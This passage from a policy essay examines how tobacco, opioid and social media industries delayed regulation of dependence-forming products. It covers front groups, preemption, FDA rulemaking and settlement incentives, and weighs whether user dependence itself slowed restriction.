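The best-known American example was the National Smokers Alliance. Burson-Marsteller, a public relations firm that worked for Philip Morris, set it up in 1993 with Philip Morris's money, and a Burson-Marsteller executive became its president. The alliance recruited smokers through advertisements, telephone calls and paid canvassers, encouraged them to contact politicians, and claimed about three million members. Many members were probably real smokers who resented being sent outside, so their complaints could be sincere even though the organisation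 was not independent. The membership figure does not show how many would have written to a legislator without prompting from paid staff.

California provides a better test of public support. In 2020 the state passed a ban on most flavoured tobacco, by 58 votes to 1 in the Assembly. Kennedy, Gray and Ballweg (2021), who write as anti-smoking campaigners, report in *Mobilizing to overcome tobacco industry interference in lawmaking* that the industry spent over $1 million on advertisements that August and funded rallies where speakers called the bill racist.

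After the governor signed the law, tobacco companies spent $21.1 million within a few weeks to collect enough signatures to force a referendum. That suspended the law until November 2022, when about 63% of voters upheld it. The companies gained nearly two years of sales without majority public support.

### Shops, restaurants and growers

Shopkeepers had a more obvious interest in the outcome, because they earn money from selling cigarettes and manufacturers pay them for product placement and promotions. When the companies appealed against Kessler's judgment, the National Association of Convenience Stores filed a brief supporting them. The appeal judges upheld most of the judgment but told the lower court to reconsider how its order applied to retailers.

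Tobacco growers depended on the crop for their living and were an important group of voters in states such as Kentucky and North Carolina. They did not always side with the manufacturers, which wanted cheap leaf. In 2000 growers sued the large cigarette companies, alleging that they had conspired to hold down leaf prices.

Restaurants are harder to classify, because many owners really feared that a smoking ban would drive customers away. But in Beverly Hills, a restaurant association fought the city's 1987 ban, and its former president later said the tobacco industry had organised the association.

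The industry also worked with unions through the Tobacco Institute's Labor Management Committee. A union that didn't care about cigarette sales might still oppose a workplace smoking ban, for example because the employer had imposed it without negotiating.

Observers can detect coordinated lobbying by comparing submissions, as the European debate over smoke-free places from 2007 to 2009 shows. Weishaar, Amos and Collin (2015), in *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy*, ran plagiarism software on 176 organisations' submissions to the European Commission. A manufacturers' confederation in Brussels had urged national associations to send identical responses to create what a tobacco wholesaler's representative called a "multiplier effect". Submissions from the Estonian, Irish, Latvian and Lithuanian associations, among others, were 96–100% similar.

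The companies had much less success outside their own trade. In the submissions, Weishaar and colleagues found only one connection between a tobacco-related organisation and a body from another sector, the German Employers' Confederation. Industry representatives blamed other businesses' reluctance to be seen with them. Another likely reason is that the proposed measure was not binding, so hotels and employers had little to lose by ignoring it.

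Similar wording is evidence that organisations coordinated, but not that any of them is fake. The Irish manufacturers' association had real members even if it copied its submission. The same study found a network of 64 health-related organisations on the other side of the debate. To identify a fake organisation, one has to know who founded and funded it, and whether it has ever opposed its funder when their interests differed.

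### Grants to respected bodies

Philip Morris also gave money to organisations that had built their reputations without its help. *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* (Patel and Schmidt, 2017) quotes a letter to a colleague from Lewis Maltby of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a constitutional rights group. Maltby wrote that in 1988 the company had given the ACLU's national office a three-year grant of $75,000 a year for a project on civil liberties at work. He added that the ACLU had worked closely with the company's public affairs staff on particular legislation. A later letter to Maltby enclosed a cheque for $100,000 for work on workplace discrimination and $25,000 for activities in 1993.

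The ACLU and Philip Morris both wanted laws to stop employers from refusing to hire smokers. Patel and Schmidt counted 29 states with some protection of this kind, and nearly all had introduced it in the late 1980s or early 1990s. In New Hampshire, the bill's sponsor said a Philip Morris lobbyist, a former speaker of the state's House, had brought the bill forward.

The letters are good evidence of payment and cooperation. They do not show that the ACLU changed its position in return, since a group that defends privacy has its own reasons to object when employers police what staff do at home. Those reasons also allowed it to make a respectable case that helped Philip Morris. Patel and Schmidt are wary of the industry's role but also favour laws against refusing to hire smokers, because such refusals fall hardest on disadvantaged people. About 45% of unemployed Americans smoked, compared with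 28% of those in full-time work.

The Tobacco Institute tried a related argument while Congress was drafting the Americans with Disabilities Act. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* (van der Eijk and Glantz, 2017) describes how the Institute's lawyers worked with civil rights groups in 1989 and 1990 to keep the bill from explicitly excluding smokers. The lawyers planned to present smoking as a perceived disability, because calling it an actual one might have meant admitting that smokers were addicted.

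In November 1989 a House committee approved a version that excluded disorders caused by illegal drugs but not nicotine use. A plan in the institute's files credited this largely to "our cooperative efforts with civil rights groups", though lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success to clients. The final law, signed in July 1990, kept similar wording and left it unclear whether smokers were covered. The institute's lawyers doubted that courts would treat smokers as disabled, but thought the argument might still influence employers. The institute then paid a lawyer, John Fox, to write training materials and speak at seminars for managers.

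Philip Morris also gave money to AIDS organisations. *‘Public enemy no. 1’* describes the company's plan to tell these organisations how much states were spending on tobacco control, in the hope that they would compete for the money. Its fundraising events for AIDS charities also helped improve its public image.

Other campaigns seemed to support public health. In states considering limits on marketing to young people, the industry introduced a programme that it said would help parents prevent their children from smoking, with endorsements from doctors and legislators. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the industry really used the programme to reassure politicians that they did not need to regulate. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that such programmes either had no effect on youth smoking or increased it. It also cites a 1989 planning document showing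 that companies knew their voluntary marketing codes were ineffective, but valued them as a way to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments.

### Why a weak state law could be useful

Some of the most valuable laws for the industry looked like restrictions on smoking. A state could require restaurants to have a non-smoking section and, in the same law, prevent its cities from banning smoking in restaurants altogether. This is an example of preemption, in which a higher level of government forbids lower levels from making their own, often stricter, rules.

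Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, explained in a 1995 interview with JAMA why the industry preferred to lobby state legislatures rather than town councils. Health campaigners were often neighbours or friends of council members, who distrusted lobbyists from elsewhere, but professional lobbyists had the advantage in a state capital. It was also easier to lobby one legislature than hundreds of councils, and state lawmakers could tell voters that they had acted on smoking.

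Illinois passed a law of this type in 1989. Its Clean Indoor Air Act allowed smoking in designated areas and prevented most local governments from adopting stricter rules, though towns that already had an ordinance could keep it. The state removed this limit on local governments in January 2006, and Chicago introduced its own smoking restrictions that month. A statewide ban on smoking in indoor workplaces, restaurants and bars followed in January 2008.

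Preemption therefore lasted about 16 years in Illinois, and a strong state law took effect two years after it ended. Without preemption, the state still might not have acted 16 years earlier, because public opinion and the evidence on secondhand smoke also changed during that time. But preemption kept Illinois cities from trying stricter rules and showing their neighbours what happened to restaurant sales.

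Other states were also removing provisions that preempted local smoking rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 19 states with such provisions for government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2004, and 12 at the end of 2009.

### How the 1998 settlement gave states a stake

The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998 required cigarette makers to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The payments continue after that, and their size depends on how many cigarettes the companies ship in the United States. Suppose V is this year's shipments, V₀ is shipments in 1997, and B is the base payment after an inflation increase of at least 3% a year. When shipments are below their 1997 level, the agreement's volume adjustment gives a payment of roughly

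B × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − V/V₀)].

If shipments are 20% lower than in 1997, for example, the payment is 19.6% smaller than it would otherwise be. The inflation increase roughly offsets a decline in shipments of about 3% a year, but a faster decline leaves the states with less money.

Payments under the agreement can also shrink if the companies that signed it lose market share to those that did not. A state can avoid its part of that reduction by passing and enforcing a law that makes the companies that did not sign set money aside for future claims. This gives states a reason to protect the large manufacturers from cheaper rivals.

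To get the money sooner, several states sold bonds to be repaid from future settlement payments. Selling the payments outright can reduce a state's stake in cigarette sales, because investors bear the loss if smoking falls faster than expected. But in 2003, California and New York promised to ask their legislatures for money if settlement payments did not cover some of their bonds, which left taxpayers exposed to a drop in cigarette sales.

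The states' interest in being paid became obvious in spring 2003. That March, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading people who bought light cigarettes. To stop the plaintiffs from collecting while it appealed, the company had to post a $12 billion bond guaranteeing that it could pay if it lost. Philip Morris said it could not raise that much and might have to file for bankruptcy, which put its April payment to the states at risk.

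Attorneys general from more than 30 states asked the judge to reduce the bond. Many of their offices had sued the same company a few years before. The judge agreed to a much smaller guarantee, and the appeal went ahead. In December 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict (CSP Daily News, *Cigarette Makers Lose Lawsuit*). The court reasoned that federal regulators had authorised the word "light", an argument that the federal appeal court rejected in Kessler's case in 2009.

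The attorneys general intervened in a private lawsuit in Philip Morris's favour because their states needed its money, although they did not ask for the verdict to be overturned, and there is a fair argument that no defendant should lose the chance to appeal because the bond is too large. They had acquired this financial interest by suing the company, which had not created these allies or given them a grant to win their support.

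That stake did not stop states from taxing and restricting smoking. Many raised cigarette taxes after 1998, since a higher tax can bring in more revenue even as it reduces sales. Illinois was still receiving settlement payments when it let its cities restrict smoking and then banned it in indoor public places statewide.

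## Was it dependence that delayed restriction?

Grants, front groups and settlement payments could have slowed restriction even if every smoker had been able to quit at will. Dependence is a separate possible cause, and it should have produced a different pattern of delay. If lawmakers held back because smokers found it hard to quit, we would expect them to have hesitated most over measures that took cigarettes away and least over measures that required no change from smokers, such as a printed warning.

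### The steps from 1964 to 2009

| Year | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1964 | The Surgeon General's committee links smoking to lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission orders packs and advertisements to warn that smoking may cause death. |
| 1965 | Congress substitutes a milder warning, on packs only. |
| 1970 | Congress bans cigarette advertising on radio and television and strengthens the warning. |
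| 1976 | Congress removes tobacco from the authority of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. |
| 1984 | Congress changes the warning again. |
| 1992 | Congress ties some federal grants to state bans on selling tobacco to under-18s. |
| 1996 | The FDA claims authority over cigarettes and issues rules to protect minors. |
| 1998 | Cigarette makers and 46 states sign the Master Settlement Agreement. |
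| 2000 | The Supreme Court rules that the FDA has no authority over tobacco. |
| 2009 | Congress gives the FDA that authority, with limits. |

The history of the warnings doesn't fit the idea that dependence delayed restriction. A warning causes no withdrawal, yet Congress replaced "may cause death" with "may be hazardous to your health" and barred any requirement for other health statements on the pack. In the same law, Congress gave an economic reason, saying it wanted to protect commerce and the national economy as far as it could while informing consumers. Scientific doubt probably mattered more before 1964 than afterward, although the word "may" suggests that the companies' campaign still had some effect.

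Congress also intervened when other bodies gained power over cigarettes. It overrode the Federal Trade Commission in 1965, and the 1976 law followed a court ruling that the product safety commission could regulate cigarettes under an existing statute on hazardous substances. Smokers' withdrawal probably did not prompt either decision, since neither agency had yet prevented anyone from getting cigarettes.

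### What the FDA said about addicted smokers

The best evidence that dependence restrained a regulator comes from the FDA's 1996 rule, which left adults free to buy cigarettes. The rule would have barred free samples, most vending machines and sales to under-18s, required photo identification from buyers under 27, and limited most print advertising to black text on white. The proposal drew more than 700,000 comments, a record for the agency.

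According to Justice O'Connor's opinion for the Supreme Court, the FDA explained that it had not imposed a ban because so many users were addicted that a ban would probably be "dangerous." Users might suffer extreme withdrawal, doctors and existing medicines might not be able to treat them all, and a black market might sell them something worse. This argument rests almost entirely on the harm of withdrawal. But the FDA also had a legal reason to make it, because it had to justify leaving on sale a product it had just called unsafe, so it may have overstated how much the fear of withdrawal influenced officials.

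Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued, and in March 2000 they won by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required any drug or device on the market to be safe for its intended use. The FDA had found cigarettes unsafe for any use, so it would have to ban them if the Act covered them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, and had rejected several bills to give the FDA authority over tobacco. The majority concluded that the Act could not cover cigarettes.

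O'Connor accepted that withdrawal and black markets might be relevant to good policy. But the statute required the agency to judge whether a product was safe for the people using it, not whether removing it would do more harm than leaving it on the market. She thought it implausible to count satisfying an addiction as a health benefit of cigarettes. The four dissenters would have let the agency choose a remedy short of a ban.

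The majority's reading of the statute, not smokers' dependence, blocked the FDA's 1996 rule. On that reading, the agency had to either ban cigarettes or leave them unregulated, because they were too dangerous for mild regulation, and they were too well established for the agency to ban. If all smokers could have quit painlessly, the FDA would have lost its reason for not banning cigarettes, and the majority would have reached the same result more quickly.

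Congress may have wanted cigarettes to stay on sale partly because politicians expected smokers to resist a ban. In 1964 Anthony Celebrezze, the health secretary, advised against giving the FDA authority over smoking products because doing so might outlaw cigarettes, which he did not think Americans would accept after their experience of alcohol prohibition. His advice suggests that politicians expected resistance, but we can't tell from it how much would have come from smokers who could not quit and how much from those who enjoyed cigarettes and saw no reason to quit.

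### The limits in the 2009 law

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 ended the all-or-nothing problem by letting the FDA set standards for tobacco products if they were "appropriate for the protection of the public health". But the agency could not ban all cigarettes, according to *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?*, a Food and Drug Law Institute article by a former head of policy at the FDA's tobacco centre. Nor could it cut nicotine to zero. The Act's stated reason for withholding these decisions from the agency is their importance, and it doesn't mention nicotine withdrawal. States and cities could still ban sales.

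A cap on nicotine is a middle option between a ban and the status quo. The FDA raised the idea in March 2018, dropped it in 2019 and announced a new plan in 2022. On 16 January 2025, four days before a change of president, it published a proposed rule, *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025), which would limit nicotine to 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco. RTTNews' *FDA proposes to reduce nicotine in cigarettes* reports that the agency's model predicted that more than 12.9 million smokers would stop within a year of the rule taking effect, and that by 2100 about 48 million young people would not have started.

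Parts of the proposed rule would soften withdrawal. Companies would have two years to comply, but would then have to cut nicotine all at once rather than gradually, according to Roll Call's *FDA moves to limit nicotine in cigarettes, some other tobacco* (2025). The rule would also leave other sources of nicotine on sale, including e-cigarettes, pouches and smokeless tobacco, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule*.

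The proposed nicotine cap has stalled. In September 2025 it appeared under "Completed Actions" in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), which lists rules the department is working on or has finished with. The entry next to it was a ban on menthol cigarettes, which the White House had withdrawn in January. A mid-2026 version of FDA's *List of Rules and Regulations Related to Tobacco Products* still showed the nicotine cap as a proposed rule with no final version.

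Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* (2025) reports that manufacturers called the nicotine limit effectively zero and therefore illegal, said nobody had shown it to be technically achievable, and pointed to the cost. ITG Brands estimated that carrying it out would take at least eight to twelve years. The suffering of smokers was not central to the manufacturers' objections. FDLI lists other possible reasons for the delay: the administration's general opposition to new rules, staff cuts at the tobacco centre, and industry donations, including $8.5 million from a Reynolds subsidiary to the main group supporting Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. The timing of a donation doesn't prove that it influenced the decision, and an administration that wanted fewer rules in general might have shelved this one anyway.

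Graphic warnings are a useful comparison because they take nothing away from smokers. The 2009 Act ordered the FDA to require them. A court struck down the first version on free speech grounds. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the delay of the second, because the agency had probably exceeded its narrow power to adjust the warnings when it added two new ones (Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*). American packs still do not carry the pictures 17 years after Congress asked for them, so litigation can delay a restriction for that long even when dependence plays no part.

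### Twenty-two attempts to end sales

A ban on sales should be the hardest measure for dependent smokers to accept. McDaniel and Malone (2020), in *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts*, looked for every such American proposal from 1969 onwards, using 110 industry documents, 109 news items, and public records such as minutes and draft laws. They found 22 proposals from five states, twelve cities or towns and one county. Seventeen covered all tobacco products, and the rest covered only cigarettes.

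Two of the proposed bans became law, both in California: Beverly Hills in 2019 and Manhattan Beach in 2020. Some of the others had little chance of passing. In Utah in 1998, the House minority leader made an impromptu proposal for a ban during a debate about shop displays. Members approved it by 45 votes to 11, but Republican leaders had it removed within hours.

When a proposal lasted long enough to be argued in public, shopkeepers were usually prominent. More than 50 restaurant owners and retailers went to a council meeting in North Adams, Massachusetts, and nobody spoke for the ban. In Winthrop, a town near Boston, retailers collected 2,600 signatures in 1997, and between 200 and 400 residents attended a hearing where most opposed the plan. In Westminster, also in Massachusetts, the ban would have affected only eight shops, but the board of health closed its 2014 hearing after 23 minutes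 because of the crowd's behaviour, and police escorted its members out.

Some of the people at these hearings were smokers, but their presence is weak evidence of what smokers in general wanted. Before the Winthrop hearing, Philip Morris telephoned smokers to find people who were "articulate" and "strongly opposed", so the company chose which smokers officials would hear from, as it did with the smokers' rights groups.

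Health organisations also opposed sales bans, or kept quiet about them, until 2019. In one unusual case, a 2003 bill in North Dakota would have banned both the sale and use of tobacco. The American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the state health department's own tobacco division were among those who testified against it. They said that there was no evidence a ban would work, that the public did not support one, and that it would put federal grants for tobacco control at risk. A House committee backed the bill anyway, reportedly out of frustration with these opponents, but the full House rejected it 88 to 4. Some health groups suspected that the sponsor had only wanted to embarrass them before a vote on cigarette taxes.

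Health groups' opposition gave politicians a respectable justification for voting no, though the industry had not arranged it. By 2019 these groups could cite a decade of research linking the number of tobacco shops in an area to smoking and failed attempts to quit, and many supported the Californian bans. Even with similar support, Hermosa Beach's council postponed the question, and three of its five members had reservations about the effect on local businesses. Beverly Hills and Manhattan Beach had both found advice and other help for their retailers.

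The opponents' arguments that McDaniel and Malone collected were about lost sales, lost tax revenue, adult freedom, and black markets, and none concerned the pain of withdrawal. This is weaker evidence against dependence having delayed restriction than it seems, because for much of the period the companies denied that smoking was addictive and could hardly argue that restriction would hurt addicts. The warning about black markets also depends on many customers continuing to look for cigarettes after shops stopped selling them.

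More basically, these cases are a weak test of dependence because a smoker in Westminster could have driven to the next town. A local ban would have caused very little withdrawal, but the town's eight retailers would have lost significant income. The study is therefore much more informative about retailers than about what would happen if a whole country tried to stop selling cigarettes. McDaniel and Malone also caution that their sources could not show which tactics, if any, had defeated a proposal, and that they probably missed some proposals.

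An older episode points in the other direction. Sixteen states banned cigarette sales in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and all had repealed those bans by 1927 under pressure from the industry, the public and the press. Cigarettes became far more common over the same years. Growing numbers of dependent smokers could have helped bring about repeal, but so could growing numbers of people who enjoyed smoking, or richer manufacturers.

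### Many smokers want restrictions

Dependent users often don't oppose restriction, as the idea that dependence blocks it assumes. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004) found that about 90% of smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia would not start smoking if they could choose again. In a 2015 US government survey, 68% of adult smokers wanted to stop and 55% had tried to in the past year, but only about 7% had recently succeeded.

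Experience of a restriction can also change smokers' minds. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and pubs in March 2004. Fong, Hyland and colleagues (2006) surveyed smokers there before and after the ban, and found that support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%. Afterwards, 83% of the smokers called the law a good or very good thing. Some may have accepted the law only because they could not change it, and they could still smoke outdoors. Even so, a politician who relied on Irish smokers' views in 2003 would have badly overestimated their opposition a year later.

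*Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005) found that in American and Canadian surveys, people who were likely to smoke reported being happier after cigarette taxes rose. One interpretation is that the higher price helped them smoke less or quit, as they already wanted to. Compulsive users may therefore welcome a restriction even if contented users would not, so it is risky to assume that dependent users will oppose it.

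Voters as a whole have also been more willing to accept restrictions than the history of sales bans suggests. McDaniel and Malone cite a survey in which 57% of Californians supported a gradual ban on cigarette sales. In 2018, 68% of San Francisco's voters upheld a ban on flavoured tobacco, although R.J. Reynolds had run advertisements comparing the ban to Prohibition.

### Three products that users defended

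In other cases users did resist, and politicians retreated. The first involved saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats. It had little choice, because a 1958 law forbade food additives that caused cancer in animals. Dieters and people with diabetes wrote to Congress in great numbers, partly at the urging of a trade association that bought newspaper advertisements. By November Congress had suspended the ban and required a warning label instead, and it kept renewing the suspension. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose through a process in rats that did not apply to people.

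This did not require anyone to be dependent on saccharin. A person with diabetes who lost it would have been about as well off as before she discovered it, so she would have lost only its usefulness. That loss was large because there was no substitute. Users can evidently block a restriction within months simply because they like a product and cannot replace it. In this case, they were also right about the risk.

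Flavoured e-cigarettes are a harder case, because they contain nicotine and some users had switched to them from cigarettes. In September 2019, after a sharp rise in teenage vaping, the Trump administration announced a plan to remove every flavour except tobacco. Users' groups and shop owners protested together outside the White House on 9 November, as pictured in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* (Burr, 2026). The January 2020 policy covered flavoured cartridges but exempted menthol, disposable devices and refillable tanks.

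Some protesters faced nicotine withdrawal, some feared going back to smoking, and some owned shops that could lose business. The retreat doesn't show which of these concerns mattered to the White House, or whether it was mainly trying to avoid losing votes in an election year.

Later events were less dramatic but may have mattered more. In May 2026 the FDA posted guidelines that could let more unauthorised vapes and nicotine pouches onto the market. The guidelines surprised senior officials in the agency's own tobacco centre (AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026)). Current and former officials said hundreds more products might follow (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice's *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (2026)).

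Burr, who represented tobacco-growing North Carolina in Congress for 28 years, was arguing for looser rules when he blamed slow approvals for the estimated 86% of American e-cigarettes that are illicit. But if that estimate is even close to correct, the FDA's fear of a black market in 1996 seems reasonable, at least for a product that is cheap to import and whose users want more choice than the law allows.

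TikTok, the video app, is the most recent of the three. In March 2024, as Congress considered banning the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it, TikTok showed users a notice urging them to call their representatives. Congressional offices received a flood of calls, and a House committee approved the bill the same day, 50 to 0. The bill became law in April, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025. The app went dark for less than a day. President Trump then repeatedly suspended enforcement until a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business in January 2026.

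Users' calls thus failed in Congress, where they may have confirmed members' fears about what the app's owner could do. The size of the audience seems to have mattered more to a president who credited TikTok with helping him reach young voters. But a major Republican donor's firm also owned a large stake in ByteDance, so money is again a rival explanation. The episode also provides little evidence about compulsive use. Hundreds of thousands of people signed up for another Chinese app, RedNote, in the days before the deadline. That looks more like annoyance than an inability to give up TikTok in particular, though they may have found it hard to go without any such feed.

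### Why users are usually quiet, and when that matters

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) offers an explanation of why protests like these are rare. When a large group shares a benefit, each member gains very little from her own effort and enjoys the result whether or not she helped. Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily.

A manufacturer can have far more financial incentive than a smoker to fight a ban, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ban would cost a smoker $400, and her letter has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it. The letter is worth $0.0004 to her. If dependence raised her loss from $100 to $400, it increased the letter's value only from $0.0001 to $0.0004. A manufacturer with $1 billion at stake should be willing to spend up to $10 million to lower the chance of a ban by one percentage point.

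People do write such letters, often because they are angry, and users of AI chatbots have protested without prompting when a company withdrew a model they liked. But Olson's argument explains why a company usually has to make protest easy, as Philip Morris did with its telephone calls and TikTok with its notice. It also explains why eight shopkeepers in Westminster could matter more than the town's smokers. Dependence still helps delay restriction indirectly, because customers who cannot stop buying provide much of the money that a manufacturer spends on lobbying.

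The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that large internet platforms have power because consumers use them constantly and value their convenience. Politicians expect voters to be furious if a rule disrupts the service, so they avoid proposing one even when nobody has protested. This power weakens when a scandal leads people to think about the platform as citizens rather than customers.

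The theory fits products that people use every day and would miss within hours. It is hard to test because a restriction that nobody proposes leaves little evidence. It also does not require dependence in the sense used here, since millions of people might defend a convenient service that they could easily give up. To show that dependence had an effect beyond that of popularity, a researcher would have to compare products that are equally popular but differ in how badly people fare without them.

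### When withdrawal outweighs the gain

Whether dependence should stop a restriction is a separate question from whether it did, and a simple sum helps to answer it. For each current user, let A be the expected harm that a restriction avoids, B the useful benefit it takes away, and W the withdrawal cost. The net gain per user is

A − B − W.

In this invented example, A is $500 per user and B is $200. If W is $100, the restriction yields a net gain (A − B − W) of $200 per user. If users are more dependent and W is $400, it yields a net loss of $100. If a gradual phase-out, with treatment for those who need it, cut W to $150, the restriction would yield a net gain of $150. The slower timetable would also let some harm continue, but even if that reduced A by $100, the net gain would be $50.

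The FDA reasoned in a similar way in 1996, when it rejected a sudden ban and proposed to protect people who had not started.

People who have not started have no withdrawal cost, so a restriction gains $300 for each of them, assuming they would have had the same harm and benefit as current users. Even the abrupt version, which loses $100 per current user, produces a net gain if it also protects more than one future user for every three current ones. A law can also treat the two groups differently, as Brookline, Massachusetts, did in 2020 when it prohibited tobacco sales to anyone born in or after 2000 but let existing adult smokers go on buying cigarettes.

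Multiplying A − B − W by the number of current users changes the size of the gain or loss but not its sign. The exception is when W itself depends on how many users there are, as the FDA feared it would if millions of smokers sought treatment at once.

The number of users matters a great deal politically. Ten thousand users are too few to worry most legislators, and their spending pays for little lobbying. A hundred million users include voters in every district, support a large industry and its retailers, and give a president a reason to suspend a law that Congress has passed and the Supreme Court has upheld. A restriction with the same gain per user could pass easily in a product's first years and be almost impossible to pass a decade later, even if no individual user had become more dependent.

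## Do the opioid and social media archives show the same pattern?

Opioid makers and social media companies did many of the things cigarette makers had done, although their products are very different. Prescription opioids relieve severe pain, so any restriction could hurt patients who benefit from them. Social media contains no drug, which makes it a closer comparison for AI.

### How opioid makers explained away addiction

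In 1989 the American physicians David Weissman and David Haddox described a 17-year-old with leukaemia whose demands for pain medicine looked to hospital staff like addiction. They concluded that his doctors had given him too little, and called his behaviour "pseudoaddiction". Haddox later became an executive at Purdue, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue and other companies promoted the idea in leaflets, websites and courses for doctors. According to this theory, a patient who asked for a drug by name or hoarded pills might just need a higher dose.

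Doctors were supposed to diagnose pseudoaddiction if the behaviour stopped once the patient got enough medicine. But a larger dose also relieves withdrawal, so an addicted patient could pass the same test. A doctor who relied on it could mistake relief from withdrawal for proof that the drug was useful.

Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction: Fact or Fiction?*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea and none that had tested it empirically. All four articles that took a position and acknowledged drug company funding supported the idea. Some patients surely get too little pain relief, perhaps including the boy with leukaemia, but nobody had shown how often this explained behaviour that looked like addiction.

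The evidence of what Purdue told doctors is firmer. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to a federal charge of misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that some of its supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive than other opioids and less likely to cause withdrawal. Purdue's president, Richard Sackler, privately blamed the people who misused the drug. He wrote in a 2001 email, which Massachusetts later quoted in a lawsuit, that the company had to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible".

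### Patient groups and the 2016 law

*Fueling an Epidemic* (2018), a report by Democratic staff of a Senate committee, found that five opioid makers gave nearly $9 million to 14 patient groups and medical societies between 2012 and 2017. Several of these groups criticised the 2016 guideline from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which urged caution in prescribing opioids. An older group, the American Pain Foundation, got about 90% of its 2010 funding from drug and device companies. It closed in 2012 as another Senate committee began to investigate such ties.

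Many patients had good reason to fear losing their medicine, whoever funded the groups that represented them. In 2019 the FDA warned that withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide had occurred among patients whose doctors stopped or sharply reduced their opioids. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied 113,618 American patients on stable, relatively high doses. Those whose doctors reduced the dose had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among the others. Doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already doing badly, which would explain part of the gap. Still, opponents of opioid restrictions could point to suffering among patients who lost their medicine, while opponents of cigarette bans had hardly mentioned such suffering among smokers.

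The 2016 Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act also invoked patients' needs. Previously, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which licenses companies to handle opioids, could immediately suspend a licence to prevent an "imminent danger" to public health or safety. The Act narrowed this power by requiring a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. That is hard to show when a warehouse ships pills that someone may misuse weeks later. In ordinary cases, the Act also let companies propose corrections before they lost a licence.

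Drug distributors and pharmacy chains lobbied for the bill more visibly than opioid makers did. A 2017 investigation by the Washington Post and 60 Minutes found that industry political committees had given at least $1.5 million to the 23 lawmakers who sponsored versions of the bill. Supporters argued that vague rules were making distributors refuse orders for patients in genuine pain. Both houses passed the bill without a recorded vote.

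The Act cannot have caused most of the decline in enforcement, because the decline came first. The DEA's immediate suspensions fell from 65 in fiscal year 2011 to nine in fiscal year 2014. Former DEA investigators blamed agency lawyers who had begun to demand more evidence. Congress then made it harder for a later, bolder DEA to restore enforcement.

### What happened when OxyContin became harder to misuse

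In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. People could no longer easily snort or inject a dose meant to last 12 hours. The new pill still worked when swallowed, so patients who took it as prescribed lost little, but the change was a sudden restriction for people who were dependent on the old one.

Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012) surveyed 2,566 people entering treatment for opioid dependence before and after the change. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8%. Of the 103 users interviewed in more depth, about a quarter had found a way to defeat the new pill, and two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

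People in treatment may not be typical, so economists looked at deaths across states. The new pill arrived everywhere at once, but it should have had the largest effect where many people had misused the old one. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) used federal surveys from 2004 to 2009 to measure OxyContin misuse in each state, then compared heroin deaths before and after 2010. Heroin deaths rose faster in the states with more misuse. The paper attributes up to 80% of the threefold national increase in heroin deaths after 2010 to the reformulation.

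Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) used a different method and similarly estimated that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. Both estimates could be too high if heroin was becoming cheaper in the same states for unrelated reasons, although heroin deaths began rising within weeks of the new pill's arrival.

In the earlier sum, the harm of withdrawal (W) to current users cancelled the harm avoided (A). A harder pill could still have protected people who had not yet started, but Powell and Pacula later found that deaths involving fentanyl, a more potent opioid, also grew faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. Even so, this evidence supports expanding treatment first more than it supports leaving the product alone, because the old pill was also killing people and creating new dependent users.

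Purdue had a commercial reason to support this restriction. In 2013 the FDA refused to approve generic copies of the original OxyContin because it was easier to abuse than the new version. That decision protected the new version from cheaper competitors.

### What TikTok and Meta employees wrote about users

Some of TikTok's internal findings became public by accident when reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found that they could read passages the state had blacked out in its October 2024 lawsuit against the company. TikTok had estimated that a user forms a habit after 260 videos. Some videos last only eight seconds, so the state's lawyers calculated that a user could reach that number in under 35 minutes, and said such a user was likely to become addicted.

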